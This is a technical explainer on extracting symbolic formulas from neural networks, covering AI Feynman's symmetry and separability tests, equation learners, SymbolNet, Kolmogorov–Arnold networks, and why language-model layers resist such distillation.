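A researcher can claim exact recovery of a law only if the law is known independently, as in a simulation or a rediscovery. Before the search, the researcher should decide which transformations are allowed when comparing the formula with the law, since almost any near miss can be excused afterwards. Using only those transformations, the formula must simplify to the true one, with no spurious terms and with constants that match within the uncertainty of the fit. Symbolic regression should also produce the same form from several separately trained networks.

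When the law is unknown, the strongest justified claim is that the formula holds to a stated accuracy over a stated range. The formula becomes a serious candidate for a law if it also predicts measurements well outside the range used to find it, has consistent units and behaves sensibly in limiting cases.

A formula can rarely match the network exactly, because an MLP with ReLU is piecewise linear and most laws are not. When it doesn't, researchers should report the measured difference between the formula's outputs and the network's, and how much the prediction error changes when the formula replaces the component.

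## Using a trained network to find symmetry and separability

A trained network can help a search even if no formula replaces it. The researcher trains a plain MLP on measurements of an unknown function, uses it to test whether the function has a structure that would shrink the search, and then discards it. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) automates this process. It tests whether the data support splitting the function into parts, whereas the designer of a graph network decides in advance that the answer is a sum over pairs. AI Feynman fits most of its formulas directly to the measurements, so the network's errors affect the result mainly through the choice of split.

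### The steps of the program

AI Feynman starts from a table of inputs and outputs, with the units of each variable if the user knows them. It first tries the methods that need the least computation.

1. Dimensional analysis combines the variables into quantities without units, such as the ratio of two masses. There are usually fewer of these than there were variables.
2. A polynomial fit tries every degree up to 4. This only requires solving linear equations.
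3. A brute-force search tries all formulas in order of length until one fits or the time runs out. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 on transformed outputs. The formula for the distance between two points, for example, becomes a polynomial once the program squares the output.
4. If all this fails, the program trains an MLP on the table and tests it for symmetry and separability. A successful test gives one or two new tables with fewer variables, and the program starts again at step 1 on each.

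Step 4 needs a network because the tests require values of the function at points that the table doesn't contain. Take translational symmetry, which means that

f(x, y) = f(x + a, y + a) for every a.

If f(x + a, y + a) = f(x, y) for every a, then choosing a = −y gives f(x, y) = f(x − y, 0), so the function depends only on the difference x − y. Testing this with the table alone would require pairs of rows with exactly the same difference and the same values of all the other variables. Random measurements almost never include such pairs, but the MLP can estimate the output at any shifted point. If the symmetry holds, the program replaces the columns for x and y with one for x − y and keeps the measured outputs. It runs similar tests for sums, products and ratios.

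A function is additively separable if f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y). In that case

f(x, y) + f(x′, y′) = f(x, y′) + f(x′, y),

because both sides equal g(x) + g(x′) + h(y) + h(y′). The multiplicative version, for f(x, y) = g(x)h(y), is

f(x, y) × f(x′, y′) = f(x, y′) × f(x′, y).

The four points are the corners of a rectangle. For f = x(1 + y), the values at (1, 2) and (3, 5) are 3 and 18, and the values at the other two corners, (1, 5) and (3, 2), are 6 and 9. Both pairs multiply to 54, but they add up to 21 and 15, so the function separates into a product and not into a sum. AI Feynman sets x′ and y′ to the averages of the two variables and repeats the test at every data point. With more than two variables, it tries every way of dividing them into two groups.

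After a multiplicative split, the program finds a formula for the first factor from the network's outputs, with y held at its average. It then divides the measured outputs by this formula and searches for the second factor in the result.

The program also tries setting two variables equal. For the normal distribution exp(−θ²/2σ²)/√(2πσ²), setting θ = σ leaves a simple function of σ. Dividing the original by this function removes the square root, and the logarithm of what remains is ½ − θ²/2σ², which is short enough to find by brute force.

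### Newton's law with nine variables

Udrescu and Tegmark's main example is the gravitational force between two bodies,

F = Gm₁m₂/((x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²).

The program treats G as a variable too, which makes nine inputs.

| Step | Result | Variables left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | G, two masses, six coordinates | 9 |
| Dimensional analysis | a = m₂/m₁, b = x₂/x₁, c = y₂/x₁, d = y₁/x₁, p = z₂/x₁, q = z₁/x₁ | 6 |
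| Translational symmetry | u = c − d replaces c and d | 5 |
| Translational symmetry | w = p − q replaces p and q | 4 |
| Multiplicative separability | one factor in a, another in b, u and w | 1 and 3 |

Dimensional analysis divides the force by Gm₁²/x₁², which turns the law into a/((b − 1)² + (c − d)² + (p − q)²). The x-coordinates no longer show translational symmetry because x₁ has become the unit of length, so x₂ − x₁ appears as b − 1. The program then splits the expression into two factors, a and the inverse of a polynomial. It finds the second by inverting the outputs and fitting the polynomial, so it doesn't need a brute-force search for the whole law.

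Without the units, the program still finds the law but uses the network six times: three times to find the coordinate differences, twice to group G with the masses, and once to separate that group from the rest. Even with units, the program needed a million data points and about 100 minutes to find this equation, and it tolerated noise of only 0.001 per cent of the typical output.

### Reading modules from the gradient

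The first AI Feynman could only combine two variables by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing them. Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *AI Feynman 2.0*, removed this restriction by using the network's gradient, the list of its partial derivatives. Suppose that x and y affect the output only through some intermediate quantity h:

f(x, y, z) = g(h(x, y), z).

If g₁ is the derivative of g with respect to its first argument, the chain rule gives

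∂f/∂x = g₁ · ∂h/∂x and ∂f/∂y = g₁ · ∂h/∂y.

Only g₁ can depend on z, and it cancels when one derivative is divided by the other:

(∂f/∂x)/(∂f/∂y) = (∂h/∂x)/(∂h/∂y).

The ratio therefore depends on x and y but not on z. The converse also holds, at least locally. For a fixed z, the ratio determines the direction of the curves in the x–y plane along which f is constant. If the ratio is the same for every z, the curves are too, and h can be any function that gives each curve its own value.

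In the relativistic sum of three velocities, in units of the speed of light, the first two combine into h = (v₁ + v₂)/(1 + v₁v₂), and the same rule combines h with v₃. The ratio of the sum's derivatives with respect to v₁ and v₂ is (1 − v₂²)/(1 − v₁²). At v₁ = 0.5 and v₂ = 0.2 it is 1.28 for any v₃, so v₁ and v₂ form a module. For f = xz + y, the ratio of the derivatives with respect to x and y is z, so x and y do not form a module, although x and z do.

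In practice, the program fixes x and y at a data point, takes values of z from other data points, and computes the direction vⱼ of the gradient in the x–y plane for each. It measures how much the directions vary by

V = 1 − max over μ of the average of (μ · vⱼ)²,

where μ and vⱼ have length 1. V is 0 if all the gradients lie along one line, and ½ if half of them lie along the x-axis and half along the y-axis. The program computes V for every group of up to three variables and chooses the group with the lowest median. Only then does it search for a formula for h, by looking for one whose gradient has the same direction. The test cannot distinguish h from h³ or eʰ, but this is harmless because g can absorb the difference.

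A related test applies when only two variables remain. If f = F(g(x) + h(y)), the ratio of the partial derivatives of f with respect to x and y is g′(x)/h′(y), which is multiplicatively separable. For f = (x⁴ + y⁴)^(1/4) the ratio is x³/y³, so g′ = x³ and h′ = y³. Integrating both and adding the results gives the new variable x⁴/4 + y⁴/4, and the last step is to find F. The test uses second derivatives of the logarithm of the ratio, so the network needs smooth activation functions and can't use ReLU.

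### Tests against Eureqa

Udrescu and Tegmark collected 100 equations from Feynman's lectures and 20 harder ones from other physics textbooks. They generated 100,000 data points for each, with most inputs drawn uniformly between 1 and 5, and allowed two hours of computing time per equation. In the AI Feynman 2.0 paper, Udrescu and colleagues added 12 equations with modular structure, choosing them all before testing any.

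| Equations | Eureqa | AI Feynman | AI Feynman 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from Feynman | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 harder | 15% | 90% | 90% |
| 12 modular | 42% | 42% | 100% |

(The 2.0 paper gives the first version 85 per cent on the harder set, where the original paper reports 90.)

The score of 100 per cent overstates the lead over Eureqa. Udrescu and Tegmark tuned their program on those 100 equations, and they describe only a separate set of 20 harder equations as a test set. AI Feynman also used the units of the variables, and it solved 93 equations without that information. According to their list of methods, dimensional analysis alone solved about a quarter of the 100 equations. Only seven of the 100 needed a test on the network, compared with seven of the 20 harder equations. Most of the lead on the basic set therefore came from units and a systematic search, and the network mattered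 more on the harder equations.

La Cava and colleagues add that Eureqa is closed-source, so nobody can ensure that it uses the same amount of computation as a competitor. They also point out that nobody had shown Eureqa to be the strongest rival.

The 12 modular equations are a test of functions with the structure that version 2.0 looks for. One of them is

xyz − z√(1 − x²)√(1 − y²) − y√(1 − x²)√(1 − z²) − x√(1 − y²)√(1 − z²),

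for which the program returned cos(arccos x + arccos y + arccos z). The two are equal, and the short form displays a structure that the long one hides. All the physics equations in these tests were already known, however. The physicist Nemenman (2020), in *AI theorist?*, a commentary on the first paper, answers the question in his title with "Not yet".

### Conflicting results on noise

Version 2.0 was also meant to cope better with noise. It measures errors by description length, which grows only with the logarithm of a large error, so a few bad data points have little influence. It also keeps a Pareto front of candidates at each stage where the first version had accepted or rejected them by fixed thresholds. The following table counts the 100 Feynman equations by the highest noise level at which each version found them:

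| Noise level | AI Feynman | AI Feynman 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 0 | 73 |
| 10⁻² | 39 | 15 |
| 10⁻³ | 35 | 10 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 21 | 2 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 0 |

Independent test results were much less favourable. On SRBench, AI Feynman lost its lead at the highest noise level, 10 per cent of the output. *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (2026) reports that AI Feynman's average R² at this level was negative. La Cava and colleagues' references indicate that they tested version 2.0, so the difference between versions does not explain the conflicting results.

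Different noise scales may explain part of the difference in results. The first AI Feynman paper and SRBench scale the noise to the size of the output, but the 2.0 paper gives only a standard deviation. If that is an absolute value, the noise is often much weaker than the same number would mean in the other two. For the potential energy U = mgz with inputs between 1 and 5, the typical output is about 33, so noise of 0.1 is only 0.3 per cent of it. SRBench also repeated each search on different splits of the data, and its common interface probably did not pass on the units.

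### How the tests fail

No trained network satisfies a symmetry exactly, so the program needs a threshold. The first version accepts a symmetry if the average mismatch is below seven times the network's validation error, and a separation if it is below ten times that error. The validation errors ranged from 0.001 to 0.1 per cent of the typical output, so with the least accurate networks the program would accept a separation with an average mismatch of nearly 1 per cent of the typical output.

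For example, take f = x + y + 0.04xy with both inputs between 1 and 5. The mismatch in the additive test averages about 0.8 per cent of the typical output. With a validation error of 0.1 per cent, the program would therefore accept the function as a sum of a part in x and a part in y. No later step could then restore the product exactly, because no table would contain both variables. A false symmetry also prevents the program from recovering the exact formula, because once x − y has replaced x and y, rows with the same difference but different outputs look like noise.

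A stricter threshold leads to the opposite error, missing separability that exists. One of the two harder equations that the first version failed to solve was for the power radiated in gravitational waves, which dimensional analysis had reduced to a constant times a²(1 + a)/b⁵. This is a function of a times a function of b, but the fifth power made the outputs vary so widely that the network was too inaccurate for the formula to pass the separability test. Brute force on the unsplit formula would have taken about two years. Udrescu and Tegmark suggest testing the logarithm or restricting the range of the inputs.

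Udrescu and colleagues argue that noise is more likely to hide real structure than to create false structure, because a network that has fitted noise looks less modular. Version 2.0 also compares the possible splits and follows the most accurate one, which makes an early mistake less likely, but it still follows only one split at each step to save time.

The network is also less reliable away from its training data. The published test for translational symmetry shifts both inputs by a = 1. If the inputs are uniformly distributed between 1 and 5, 44 per cent of the shifted points fall outside that range. The rectangle test has the same problem when two inputs are strongly correlated, because the other two corners then lie where there are no measurements. The benchmark avoids this by drawing the inputs independently, but inputs in real data are often correlated.

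Many functions have no useful structure to find. On a set of rather arbitrary combinations of elementary functions, the first AI Feynman solved 66.7 per cent and Eureqa 48.9 per cent, a much smaller lead than on the harder physics equations. Splitting may also leave a piece that is still too difficult. Version 2.0 correctly separated

α³e^(−α) cos α sin α (cos α sin² α − 1)(β − 5)

into a part in α and a part in β, but the part in α was too long for brute force. None of the tests can break up a function of one variable.

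### More general symmetries and conserved quantities

Whether a function separates depends on the coordinates. For example, x² + y³ is a function of x plus a function of y, but it no longer separates when rewritten in terms of x + y and x − y. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) applies AI Feynman to the Moon's orbit with physical knowledge built in, and cites earlier work that recovered an equation for the orbit of Mars from Kepler's Rudolphine tables. It describes automated symbolic regression as still limited by the expert's choice of coordinates and by the difficulty of telling physical effects from noise.

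*NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) uses gradients to propose new coordinates. For the distance between two points in a plane, the method used them to combine the coordinates into a single variable, (x₀ − x₁)² + (x₂ − x₃)², so the program only had to find the exponent 0.5. That test used exact function values and gradients, so its results were free of network error. In a separate test, the method recovered all 120 AI Feynman equations without noise, but only 103 when the noise was 0.1 per cent of the output's standard deviation.

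Reducing the number of variables is still valuable for newer search programs. *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* compares three of them on noise-free Feynman equations:

| Program | Up to five variables | Six or more |
|---|---|---|
| RASR | 86.7% | 22.1% |
| Flash-ANSR | 92.2% | 70.0% |
| Operon | 90.4% | 47.1% |

Only 14 equations have six or more variables, so the second column is imprecise, but all three programs did worse on them.

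A symmetry need not be a shift or a rescaling. If every point x moves a small distance in a direction v(x), f stays constant to first order when

v · ∇f = 0.

For two variables, v = (1, 1) gives translational symmetry, (x, y) gives scaling and (−y, x) gives rotation. A program could search for v instead of testing a fixed list. However, v = (−∂f/∂y, ∂f/∂x) satisfies the equation for any f, so a solution is informative only if v is much simpler than f.

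The same equation describes conserved quantities, except that v is now known and the function is unknown. If a network has learned how a system moves, v is its predicted rate of change, and the task is to find a function H with v · ∇H = 0. For a simple oscillator with position x and velocity s, v = (s, −x), and H = x² + s² works because 2xs − 2sx = 0. Any function of H also works, as in the gradient test for modules. Wetzel and colleagues review networks that find conserved quantities and methods that infer symmetry transformations. They treat these separately from networks that learn conserved quantities only implicitly, to improve their predictions.

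## Networks whose units are already mathematical operations

Symbolic distillation fits a formula to an already trained network, and the formula only approximates that network. Researchers can instead build the network out of mathematical operations and train it until most of its weights are zero, then read a formula directly from the remaining weights. Martius and Lampert (2016) call such a network an equation learner, or EQL, in *Extrapolation and learning equations*. The formula is then the same function as the network, though it can still differ from the data and from the underlying law.

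### Reading a formula from the weights

An equation learner is built like an MLP, except that the units in a layer apply different functions to their weighted sums. Identity units pass their sum on unchanged, others take its sine or cosine, and product units multiply two sums. Martius and Lampert also included sigmoid units, but training usually switched them off. The network's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of the units in the last hidden layer.

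One of their test formulas is

y = ⅓[(1 + x₂) sin(πx₁) + x₂x₃x₄].

An equation learner with two hidden layers can represent it with five active units:

| Layer | Unit | What the weights feed into it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sine | 3.14x₁ | s = sin(3.14x₁) |
| 1 | identity | x₂ | i = x₂ |
| 1 | product | x₃ and x₄ | p = x₃x₄ |
| 2 | product | 1 + i and s | q₁ = (1 + x₂) sin(3.14x₁) |
| 2 | product | i and p | q₂ = x₂x₃x₄ |
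| Output | weighted sum | 0.333q₁ + 0.333q₂ | y |

Because a product unit multiplies only two values, the depth of the network limits the degree of any polynomial it can form. One hidden layer reaches degree 2 and two hidden layers reach degree 4. Martius and Lampert wanted this limit because polynomials of high degree overfit easily and extrapolate badly.

The network for this formula had ten units of each type in every hidden layer. Two such layers and the output layer have 3,290 weights in total, and the formula needs ten of them. Training therefore has to find the right values for a few weights and set thousands of others to zero.

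### Three phases of training

The training loss is the mean squared error plus λ Σ|w|, an L1 penalty like the one on messages in a graph network but applied to the weights. Martius and Lampert switch it on only for part of the training:

1. For the first quarter of the training, λ is zero and the weights move freely.
2. Until 95 per cent of the way through, λ is positive and most weights shrink towards zero.
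3. For the last 5 per cent, λ is zero again. The program fixes every weight smaller than 0.001 in size at zero and lets the others adjust.

The free phase is needed because weights start at random values, some with the wrong sign. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero at a constant rate, while the prediction error often pulls only weakly along paths where the weights are small. A weight that has to pass through zero to reach its correct value can therefore get stuck there if the penalty is on from the start.

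The last phase corrects the bias that the penalty introduces. Suppose the true function is 2x, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and λ is 0.01. The weight that minimises the loss is 1.985, because reducing the weight slightly from 2 lowers the penalty by more than it raises the error. The last phase switches off the penalty so that the weight can return to 2, and fixes the small weights at zero so that the discarded terms can't come back.

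### Division

The original equation learner cannot divide, which rules out many physical laws. A division unit is hard to train because a/b and its slope become enormous when b is near zero. Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018), in *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*, solved this with a unit that computes

a/b if b > θ, and 0 otherwise,

and a penalty of max(θ − b, 0), which pushes small or negative denominators back above θ. The threshold θ is 1/√(t + 1), where t counts passes through the data, so it falls from 1 at the start to 0.1 after 99 passes and 0.01 after 9,999. Early in training the unit is tame, and by the end it is almost ordinary division.

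Requiring the denominator in a/b to be positive barely limits what the network can represent. If b is always negative, the network can flip the signs of both a and b without changing the quotient. If b changes sign, the quotient becomes infinite somewhere, and Sahoo and colleagues argue that measurements of a real system never include such a point.

Every 50 passes through the data, normal training pauses and the network is run on unlabelled inputs from the region where the formula will later be used. Penalties for small denominators and for outputs far larger than any expected discourage poles outside the training range.

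Division units appear only in the final layer. The network can still compute m₂Δx/r³, because two hidden layers can build m₂Δx and r³ and the final layer can divide the first by the second. To add two such forces, it would first have to put them over the common denominator r₁³r₂³, which has degree 6 and needs a third hidden layer. A graph network avoids this by computing each force separately.

### Choosing among trained networks

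A researcher trains many equation learners with different penalties and depths, and each gives one formula. Martius and Lampert rank the networks by validation error and by number of active units, then choose the network with the smallest sum of squared ranks. Sahoo and colleagues found that ranks can mislead, because networks with practically equal errors still get different ranks. They rescale both quantities to run from 0 to 1 and add the squares of those instead. Five invented networks show the difference:

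| Network | Validation error | Active units | Sum of squared ranks | Sum of squared rescaled values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0100 | 12 | 26 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.0101 | 9 | 20 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.0102 | 8 | **18** | 0.31 |
| D | 0.0103 | 5 | 20 | **0.05** |
| E | 0.0500 | 3 | 26 | 1.00 |

Ranking selects C, although D is much shorter and almost equally accurate.

Even with the improved rule, Sahoo and colleagues could not identify most of eight randomly generated formulas without 40 labelled points from outside the training range. With those points, counting units made selection worse on balance, so they selected on the two errors alone. For one formula, this cut the median extrapolation error from 0.27 to 0.02. Neither rule could identify two of the eight formulas. The 40 points are easy to obtain from a simulation, but people often extrapolate because they have no measurements in that range.

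### Extrapolation on a pendulum and a cart

Martius and Lampert trained on 1,000 simulated states of a pendulum, with the angle and angular velocity between −2 and 2 and noise of 0.01. They tested on states up to 3 ("near") and up to 4 ("far"). The root mean squared errors were:

| Model | Training range | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation learner | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| MLP | 0.014 | 0.150 | 0.364 |
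| Support vector regression | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.18 |

The equation learner returned 0.103x₂ and sin(−x₁), where the exact answers are 0.102x₂ and −sin(x₁). All three models fit the training range, but only the equation learner found the law. However, the task suits it unusually well because one of its units computes a sine.

A pendulum hanging from a moving cart is harder, since its equations contain a division by sin²(x₂) + 1. Without division units, the 2016 network did no better than an MLP far from the training range, with an error of 0.180 against 0.195, and in the near region it did worse (0.062 against 0.018). An equation learner that cannot express the law therefore has no special power to extrapolate. Sahoo and colleagues repeated the task with division units, choosing among networks with the help of the 40 outside points:

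| Model | Training range | Outside, median run | Outside, worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation learner with division | 0.010 | 0.06 | 4.20 |
| Equation learner without division | 0.010 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| MLP | 0.012 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Eureqa | 0.012 | 0.19 | 17.2 |

One of the ten runs with division units did far worse than always predicting zero, which would give an error of 0.96. This may be because a wrong denominator came close to zero outside the training range.

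They also used the learned equations to control a simulated cart with a pole attached. The pole starts hanging down, and the controller has to swing it up and balance it. The data came from 20-second trials with random pushes, during which the pole mostly stayed near the bottom. Two trials, one for training and one for choosing the network, were enough for the equation learner to succeed in most cases. An MLP trained the same way made the pole swing round but never came close to balancing it.

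### Why the right formula can be missed

An equation learner can represent the formula in the worked example, but Martius and Lampert's training found it in only one of ten runs. The other nine runs produced a formula that replaced (1 + x₂) sin(πx₁) with a product containing a cosine, which fits well between −1 and 1 but fails outside that range. When they removed the cosine units, training found the correct formula every time. Including an operator that the formula does not need can thus prevent training from finding it. The version with division units found the formula in all ten runs with cosine still available, so the problem also depends on the details of training and selection.

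Another test formula contained x₂ cos(A), where A depends on x₁. The selected network had approximated this term with sines and cosines, using five active units where the true formula needs at least six. It could do so because

sin(A + cx₂) − sin(A − cx₂) = 2 sin(cx₂) cos(A),

which is close to 2cx₂ cos(A) when cx₂ is small. The approximation even extrapolated well over the range tested. A rule that rewards the fewest units chose the wrong formula here for exactly the reason it was meant to choose the right one.

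Kim, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Integration of Neural Network-Based Symbolic Regression in Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, measured how much the result depends on the random starting weights. They trained 20 networks on each of several simple functions and counted how many recovered the function, ignoring small extra terms. They compared the L0.5 penalty, which adds up √|w| instead of |w|, with the L0 penalty, which gives each weight a random gate and penalizes the expected number of open gates.

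| Function | Success with L0.5 | Success with L0 |
|---|---|---|
| xy | 80% | 100% |
| x² | 60% | 75% |
| x³ | 30% | 5% |
| sin(2πx) | 45% | 85% |
| xy/2 + z/2 | 5% | 95% |
| x² + sin(2πy) | 20% | 80% |
| exp(−x²) | 5% | 15% |

At a success rate of 5 per cent, a researcher needs 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. A run of 20,000 passes took 37 seconds on Kim and colleagues' graphics card, so 59 runs would take about 36 minutes. Kim and colleagues consider one success enough, because the correct formula usually extrapolates far better than the others and is easy to pick out. Picking it out this way again requires data outside the training range.

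Unlike L1, the L0.5 penalty favors putting weight on one unit over splitting it between identical units. With two identical sine units, the L1 penalty is 1 whether the weights are 1 and 0 or 0.5 and 0.5, while the L0.5 penalty is 1 for the first pair and 1.41 for the second. The slope of √|w| is infinite at zero, which would disrupt training, so Kim and colleagues replace the curve below |w| = 0.01 with a smooth one that is flat at zero. The smoothed penalty no longer pushes weights all the way to zero, so a final threshold is needed to remove the small weights that remain.

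### An equation learner inside a larger network

Gradients pass through an equation learner as they do through an MLP, so it can be trained as part of a larger network. In Kim and colleagues' main demonstration, an image network takes two handwritten digits and outputs one number for each, z₁ and z₂. An equation learner then predicts the digits' sum from these numbers. The training data include labels for the sums but not for the individual digits.

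The image network learned a number z related to the true digit by −1.788z + 4.519. Adding two of these gives −1.788z₁ − 1.788z₂ + 9.04, and the equation learner returned −1.809z₁ − 1.802z₂ + 9. They then trained only on pairs with a sum below 15 and tested on the rest:

| Part after the image network | Sums below 15 | Sums of 15 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Equation learner | 91% | 83% |
| ReLU network | 92% | 0.6% |

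(These figures are for images that training had not used.)

Here the built-in formula has an advantage over distillation. If an MLP replaced the equation learner, z could be almost any invertible function of the digit, and a formula fitted afterwards would have to undo that function. A sparse equation learner penalises complicated relations during training, so the image network tends to learn a variable that keeps the formula short. The same happened with a simulated oscillator of frequency ω. The network that summarised its motion learned a number proportional to ω² rather than ω, apart from a constant. The equation of motion contains ω², so learning it directly avoids a squaring step.

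### Formulas with hundreds of inputs

Evolutionary search becomes much slower beyond about ten variables, whereas gradient descent can adjust thousands of weights at once. *SymbolNet* (Tsoi, Loncar and colleagues, 2024) uses gradient descent to fit formulas to data with 16, 784 and 3,072 inputs. It replaces the three training phases with one and gives every weight w its own trainable threshold t. The network uses a weight only while |w| is greater than t. One term in the loss raises the thresholds, while the prediction error term counteracts this by keeping useful weights large. A weight that has dropped out can return if the balance between these terms changes. Inputs and operators have thresholds too. A discarded sine becomes an identity, and a discarded product becomes a sum. The user sets the fraction of each to remove, and the term that raises the thresholds weakens as training approaches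 that fraction.

Five formulas with an average complexity of 16 identified the sources of simulated particle jets from the Large Hadron Collider with 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for a network with thousands of weights. SymbolNet did about as well as PySR and better than an older equation learner. The formula for jets from Z bosons is 0.43 exp(−6.9C²), where C is one of the 16 measured quantities.

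The formulas are not readable when the inputs are images. For handwritten digits, ten formulas with an average complexity of 90 reached 80 per cent accuracy, and reaching 90 per cent required a complexity of about 300. The formula for the digit 8 is the sine of a weighted sum of 16 pixels, rescaled, and a reader can learn very little from it about what an 8 looks like. Such formulas can still be useful to Tsoi and colleagues, who want short formulas mainly because they run quickly on specialised chips. *CP-Analyses with Symbolic Regression* (2025) adapts SymbolNet to particle physics, again because evolutionary search works poorly with many variables.

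*PruneSymNet* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) prunes the network after training instead. At each step, it keeps the connection that results in the smallest loss of accuracy. Because the choice that looks best at one step can lead to a poor formula later, it follows several candidates at once and picks the most accurate at the end.

### Learned curves on the connections

An equation learner has to be given its operators before training. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, postpones that choice. Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and others introduced it in 2024. Every connection in a KAN carries an adjustable curve, a function of one variable, and the nodes only add. The name comes from a theorem of the 1950s by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which states that any continuous function of two variables on a bounded region has the form

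f(x, y) = Σ Φₖ(φₖ(x) + ψₖ(y)), with five terms in the sum,

and similarly for more variables. The theorem doesn't promise readable curves, because the inner functions may be extremely jagged. A KAN uses smooth curves made of polynomial pieces and can have any number of layers.

Take the strength of gravity, m₂/r². A KAN with two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output has 15 curves. Since

m₂/r² = exp(ln m₂ − 2 ln r),

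three of them are enough. Training with a sparsity penalty flattens the curves that the network doesn't need, and the researcher deletes them. If all goes well, three curves remain, one from m₂, one from r and one from the hidden node to the output.

The researcher then replaces the curves one at a time. For each function p on a list, such as ln, exp, sine or a square, a program finds the constants that bring a·p(bu + c) + d closest to the curve, where u is the curve's input. The researcher substitutes the best match for the curve and retrains the remaining constants. The result might be a hidden value of u = 0.5 ln m₂ − ln r + 3 and an output of exp(2u − 6), which simplify to the correct law. The extra constants can appear because, whenever a fixed-size sum sits between two learned functions, the first can scale or shift the sum and the second can undo the change.

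The weak point is the choice of p. Suppose the data contain only distances between 1 and 2. Over that range, −2 ln r differs by less than 0.008 from

11.31/(r + 1.414) − 4.693,

which is also on the list, as a rescaled 1/u. If the learned curve is itself wrong by 0.01, its shape cannot decide between them. The wrong choice changes the predicted force by at most 0.8 per cent within the data. At r = 10 it makes the force about 2.5 times too strong, and at great distances the force levels off at 0.009m₂ instead of vanishing. Every curve brings another such decision. If each of ten curves had an independent 90 per cent chance of getting the right function, the whole formula would be right only 35 per cent of the time.

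*Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) measures how closely short sums of named functions match the active curves of trained KANs, not whether the chosen functions are the true ones. The available functions are x, x² and sine for some data sets, with additions such as 1/x for others. The program fits and scores the sums on the same inputs, and the paper warns that large terms that nearly cancel could give an accurate match with unstable constants. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) also addresses how to make the replacement step more robust.

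A KAN has more adjustable numbers than an MLP of equal width, so higher accuracy alone doesn't show that its design is better. Each KAN connection is a curve, and a curve made of five cubic pieces has eight adjustable numbers, while an MLP connection has a single weight. Between two layers of 50 units, the KAN has 20,000 adjustable numbers and the MLP has 2,500. An MLP with 20,000 could have layers nearly three times as wide. *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) cites two papers devoted to the dispute over such comparisons, *KAN or MLP: A Fairer Comparison* (2024) and a critical assessment from 2025 of KANs' claims and practical viability.

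### Built-in formulas or a search afterwards

Searching for a formula in a trained network and training an equation learner both depend on chance. If the search fails, the researcher can repeat it on the same recorded table, but if an equation learner settles on the wrong formula, the researcher has to retrain the whole network, including any image network attached to it. A run of PySR also returns a formula for each level of complexity, whereas a trained equation learner gives only one, so the researcher has to train many to get a comparable list. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent is not generally faster either, because the problem is still NP-hard.

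Little evidence shows which route finds more formulas. In Sahoo and colleagues' test on sin(πx₁)/(x₂² + 1), the equation learner succeeded in all ten runs, while Eureqa failed in four of five cases. On a more complicated formula without division, each succeeded about half the time. These tests used formulas that suit the equation learner's units, and they predate PySR.

Evolutionary search accepts almost any operator, including IF, but an equation learner needs operators that have usable gradients and are defined for every value that comes up during training. Martius and Lampert left out roots and logarithms because they are undefined for negative inputs, and *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022), a review, reports that numerical problems also kept exponentials out of the version with division. Kim and colleagues did include exponentials. Users of a KAN can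 try new functions on its trained curves without retraining from scratch, which is closer to the convenience of a separate search.

Searching for a formula after training does not work with hundreds of inputs. Building mathematical operations into the network does, but the resulting formulas are rarely short enough to understand. With fewer than about ten inputs, searching after training is usually simpler, unless the formula has to shape an intermediate variable while another part of the network is still learning it.

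Neither an equation learner nor a KAN can be extracted from an ordinary network that is already trained. A researcher could train an equation learner on that network's recorded inputs and outputs, but this is distillation with a different search program, and the resulting formula would again only approximate the network.

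## Why language models resist the method

Searches and built-in operations rarely give readable formulas for components with hundreds of inputs, and each layer of a language model has more than a thousand. A language model is a transformer that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. It keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to this vector twice. Attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, then an MLP processes each token's vector separately. The MLPs are the natural place to try distillation because each has its own inputs and outputs.

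### The number of formulas

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from 2024, the residual stream has 1,536 entries. Each MLP expands these to 8,960 values and then reduces them back to 1,536. Its three weight matrices hold 3 × 1,536 × 8,960, or about 41.3 million, weights. Replacing one MLP completely would take 1,536 formulas, each with up to 1,536 variables. For all 28 layers, 43,008 formulas would replace 1.16 billion weights.

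A formula of complexity 25, the limit that Tan and colleagues set for force laws, could use at most 13 variables, fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs. Longer formulas could use more, but they would make the search much harder. In an early version of their language model experiment, Tan and colleagues compressed the inputs of three MLPs to 32 variables and the outputs to eight. The searches still took seven to eight hours, or nearly 20 minutes per output. At that rate, the 1,536 outputs of a single layer would take about 20 days.

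Attention is harder still, because its output depends on all the earlier tokens. Tan and colleagues tested their model on passages of 1,048 tokens. At the end of such a passage, an attention head (one of several units that run in parallel in each attention step) uses up to 1.6 million numbers.

### Features that share dimensions

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi et al., 2026) identifies this, called superposition, as the main obstacle to extracting formulas from transformers.

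Suppose that three features with strengths f₁, f₂ and f₃ share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. The two recorded numbers are

f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃ and 0.87f₂ − 0.87f₃.

If only one feature is active at a time, the network can identify it from the direction of the vector. But a search on the vector's first number has to find a formula for a mixture of all three features. A graph network's messages can also be mixtures, but in a bottleneck they combine only two or three force components, which all follow the same short law. The features in a language model may be unrelated.

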